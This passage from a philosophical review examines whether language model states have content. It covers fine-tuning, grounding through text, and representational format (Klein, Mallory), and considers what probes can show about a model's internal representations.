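Grindrod objects that tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive after pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities are separate from the content of its states, and that even very simple organisms can have states with content. Their reply seems right, but tuning may leave an individual state unchanged, and it is then unclear whether tuning kept the state because it helped the model give true answers. Researchers could tune one copy of a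 model for accuracy and another for politeness, then compare how much each copy's answers depend on the state.

Learning from the prompt raises the same problem on a much shorter timescale. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment in which a model was given a prompt pairing colour names with their numerical codes and had to supply the code for a new colour. They suggest that a prompt like this can set a task with its own standard of success, without further training. If so, the same activation pattern might have different functions under different prompts, and a probe trained under one prompt might mislead under another.

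A written objective therefore strengthens the inference from a probe less than one might hope. It gives researchers a standard for judging the network's outputs, and copies saved at each stage let them test hypotheses about what training rewarded. But a conclusion about a pre-trained model may not apply to the chatbot developers make from it, even if the probe works equally well on both.

### Contact with the world

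A model trained only on text directly encounters sentences and their grammar, such as whether a subject is plural, but not facts about the world, such as a city's latitude. Harnad raised an early version of this problem in 1990, using the example of a system that knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The system can look up strings of symbols and find other strings, but it seems unable to learn what any of them refers to.

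Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It may answer sensibly when someone mentions coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think language models likewise have no way to connect words with the things they refer to.

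Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that for a state to refer to something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information. The link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still refer to it because other people told them about it. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, so a language model trained on text is also linked indirectly to the world.

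The second requirement is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case concerns models tuned on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with fewer falsehoods, and training makes the chosen answers more probable. The states that survive training do so partly because they track the facts, so they have the function of tracking them. They have this function even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, just as a heart has the function of pumping even if it fails to pump.

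Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for pre-training is more tentative and relies on efficiency. Each situation can be described in many ways, and a model that tracks the situation can predict these descriptions without memorising each one, so training tends to favour states that track it. The Othello model seems to have learned the board in this way. However, Othello has explicit rules and only a few kinds of thing to track, such as discs, squares and legal moves, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce states that track situations only in limited domains.

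Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, receives images, but its training rewards only correct matches, so it may have no states whose function is to track anything beyond what helps it match them. In a later post about the paper, they contrast such models with newer ones that control robots, where training selects at least some states because they help the robot act successfully. A probe for the position of a cup therefore has a better chance of finding a state about the cup in a robot's controller than in CLIP.

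Williams raises an objection to the claim that text links models to the world. People often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a serious problem for a simple correlation between words and objects. But stories about coconuts still contain plenty of information about their size and where they grow, so the objection counts more against the claim that a model's state registers a particular coconut than against the claim that it registers what coconuts are like.

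Other critics think that no such link would be enough. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the models lack the intentions that meaning requires, and it rejects the reply that deferring to other speakers could replace those intentions. It accepts that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. The argument is mainly about what a model's sentences mean, whereas a probe reads internal states. Neurons in V1 also lack communicative intentions, and few people deny for that reason that they represent edges.

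A reader of the post objects that a simple industrial controller also has states that engineers tuned to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this and grant the controller some very simple content, as Dretske did for the thermostat. They do not claim that having content amounts to understanding. Anyone who thinks content requires understanding will reject the whole approach, but would then also have to reject most of what neuroscientists say about representation in V1.

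A text model's limited contact with the world doesn't matter for a probe for grammatical number, but it weakens the inference from a probe for latitude or truth. In a vision experiment, the researcher can change the object in front of the animal while keeping everything else the same. In a text model's training data, facts about the world always come with facts about how people write about them, so a probe that seems to decode the first may be decoding the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's unusual training may have given it representations whose contents do not match human concepts at all. Researchers can probe only for properties they have thought to label, so a high score for "true" might mean that "true" is the closest human word for what the model tracks.

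### Format

The *format* of a representation is how it is structured, as opposed to what it is about. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* explains that format affects which operations a system can perform and which tasks are easy for it. A subway map and a written list of connections may contain the same information, but most people plan a journey faster with the map.

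Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers, the networks behind most language models, use much simpler representational formats than human minds. He defines a format by the operations it allows and what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that people need formats richer than lists to process language, and he argues that simple transformers have nothing richer than a list.

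His argument starts from two mathematical facts. Let *X* be a table with one row of numbers for each word, let *P* be an operation that reorders the rows, and let *T* be a transformer in which every position can draw on every other. Then

*T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*)

so reordering the input only reorders the output. "Cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" would produce the same vectors in a different order. Real models avoid this by adding information about each word's position to its vector, which means that word order enters as part of the content and is not built into the format.

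Most models that generate text also have a *mask*, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. If *X*[*n*] is the first *n* rows of the table, then

*T*(*X*[*n*]) ≈ *T*(*X*)[*n*]

Later words cannot change what the model has computed for earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod", where "fish" is a verb, with "To fish, you are a giant", where it is a noun. Nothing before the comma distinguishes the two. He argues that a model that cannot revise its earlier states cannot build a grammatical tree in the usual way, which requires attaching later words to earlier ones.

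Klein admits that his argument is not conclusive, because the vector for a later word could contain the whole tree up to that point, including a corrected role for "fish". He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, since every position goes through the same operations. But the mask only restricts where a model can store the tree, and later positions can draw on all the earlier ones. Klein's argument also concerns very simple models, and his examples come from OpenAI's first GPT. He has since written that he is not entirely happy with the draft but stands by its general argument.

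The second equation limits what a probe can find, whether or not Klein's conclusion is right. In a model with a mask, the vector for "fish" is the same in both sentences, so no probe on that vector can tell the verb from the noun. A researcher who probed only that position might wrongly conclude that the model never represents the difference, even though a probe on the last word could detect it.

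In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues against looking for a single format of representation. He thinks a model's weights can carry content that its temporary activations do not, and that directions in the activations and distances between them can both represent things. Some of the model's representations may be arbitrary labels, as the numbers assigned to tokens often are. Others may be *analogue*, meaning that similar vectors stand for similar things, so a little noise causes only a small error. Relations between vectors count as representations only where an operation such as attention uses them.

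Klein and Mallory disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both define format partly by what a system's operations can do. Klein's arguments concern how a model organises its positions, while Mallory also considers the structure of the space each vector lies in. A model could have a list of positions, as Klein says, and vectors with a rich analogue structure, as Mallory says. Mallory's approach seems more useful for probing because it requires evidence about each operation separately. A vector may vary in hundreds of ways that a probe can read, but later operations may be sensitive to only a few.

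The contrast with human minds is also uncertain. *When word order matters* compared transformers with the brain activity of people understanding sentences. The two diverged on sentences with similar words but different structures, as Klein would expect. But the study compared patterns of similarity, which can differ even between systems that share a format. Its reviewers called the interpretation nuanced. Nastase et al. (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, emphasise that a high-dimensional space can capture the patterns of language without explicit rules. Klein considers whether people also use simpler formats than cognitive scientists have thought, but rejects the idea because he finds the evidence for richer formats too strong.

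Klein distinguishes representing a structure from having a structured representation. A picture of a family tree contains the same information as a tree in a computer program, but the program can add a child or find a common ancestor by following the branches, which the picture does not allow. If Klein is right, a probe supports a weaker inference when the property it decodes is structural. A probe that recovers a sentence's grammatical tree from a model's activations shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model processes the sentence as a tree.

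### One concept or several

Given these differences, "representation" may mean something else in AI. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the AI concept is fundamentally different from those in cognitive science and the philosophy of science. They find differences in what gives a representation its content, whether it can misrepresent, and how it is used. If they are right, a lesson about representation in brains may not apply to AI, even though both fields use the same word.

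Others see more continuity. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack 2020) relates the concept of representation in neuroscience to the one in machine learning, and Yetman argues that language models' behaviour depends partly on the kind of representation-based processing found in biological cognition. Harding suggests how both sides could be partly right. In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a "representation". But explaining a model's mistake by saying that it took a noun for a verb requires the stronger concept from cognitive science. An activation counts as a representation in the weaker sense before anyone has probed it, and a successful probe is no better evidence for the stronger sense in AI than decoding is in neuroscience.

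Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend leaving the concept of representation open, at least for brains. They define it partly by its purpose, to help explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. Scientists do not yet know what a successful explanation will look like or which neural properties it will mention, so a precise definition now might exclude the right ones. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa compare "representation" with "homology", a biological concept that remains imprecise. Favela and Machery, who criticize the concept of representation, also mention the option of living with its imprecision in a summary of their survey, and note that biologists have done so with "gene". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still reject using the word merely for professional gain.

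A commenter on their post asks how scientists will recognise success if the concept's goal is still unspecified. This is easier to answer for artificial networks, where researchers can test an explanation by intervening. According to the later post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, a theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles (the states that carry content), and help predict the effects of interventions. Researchers can apply these standards to particular claims without first settling the definition of "representation". A probe alone can suggest which state might be a vehicle, but it cannot confirm this, and it meets none of the other standards.
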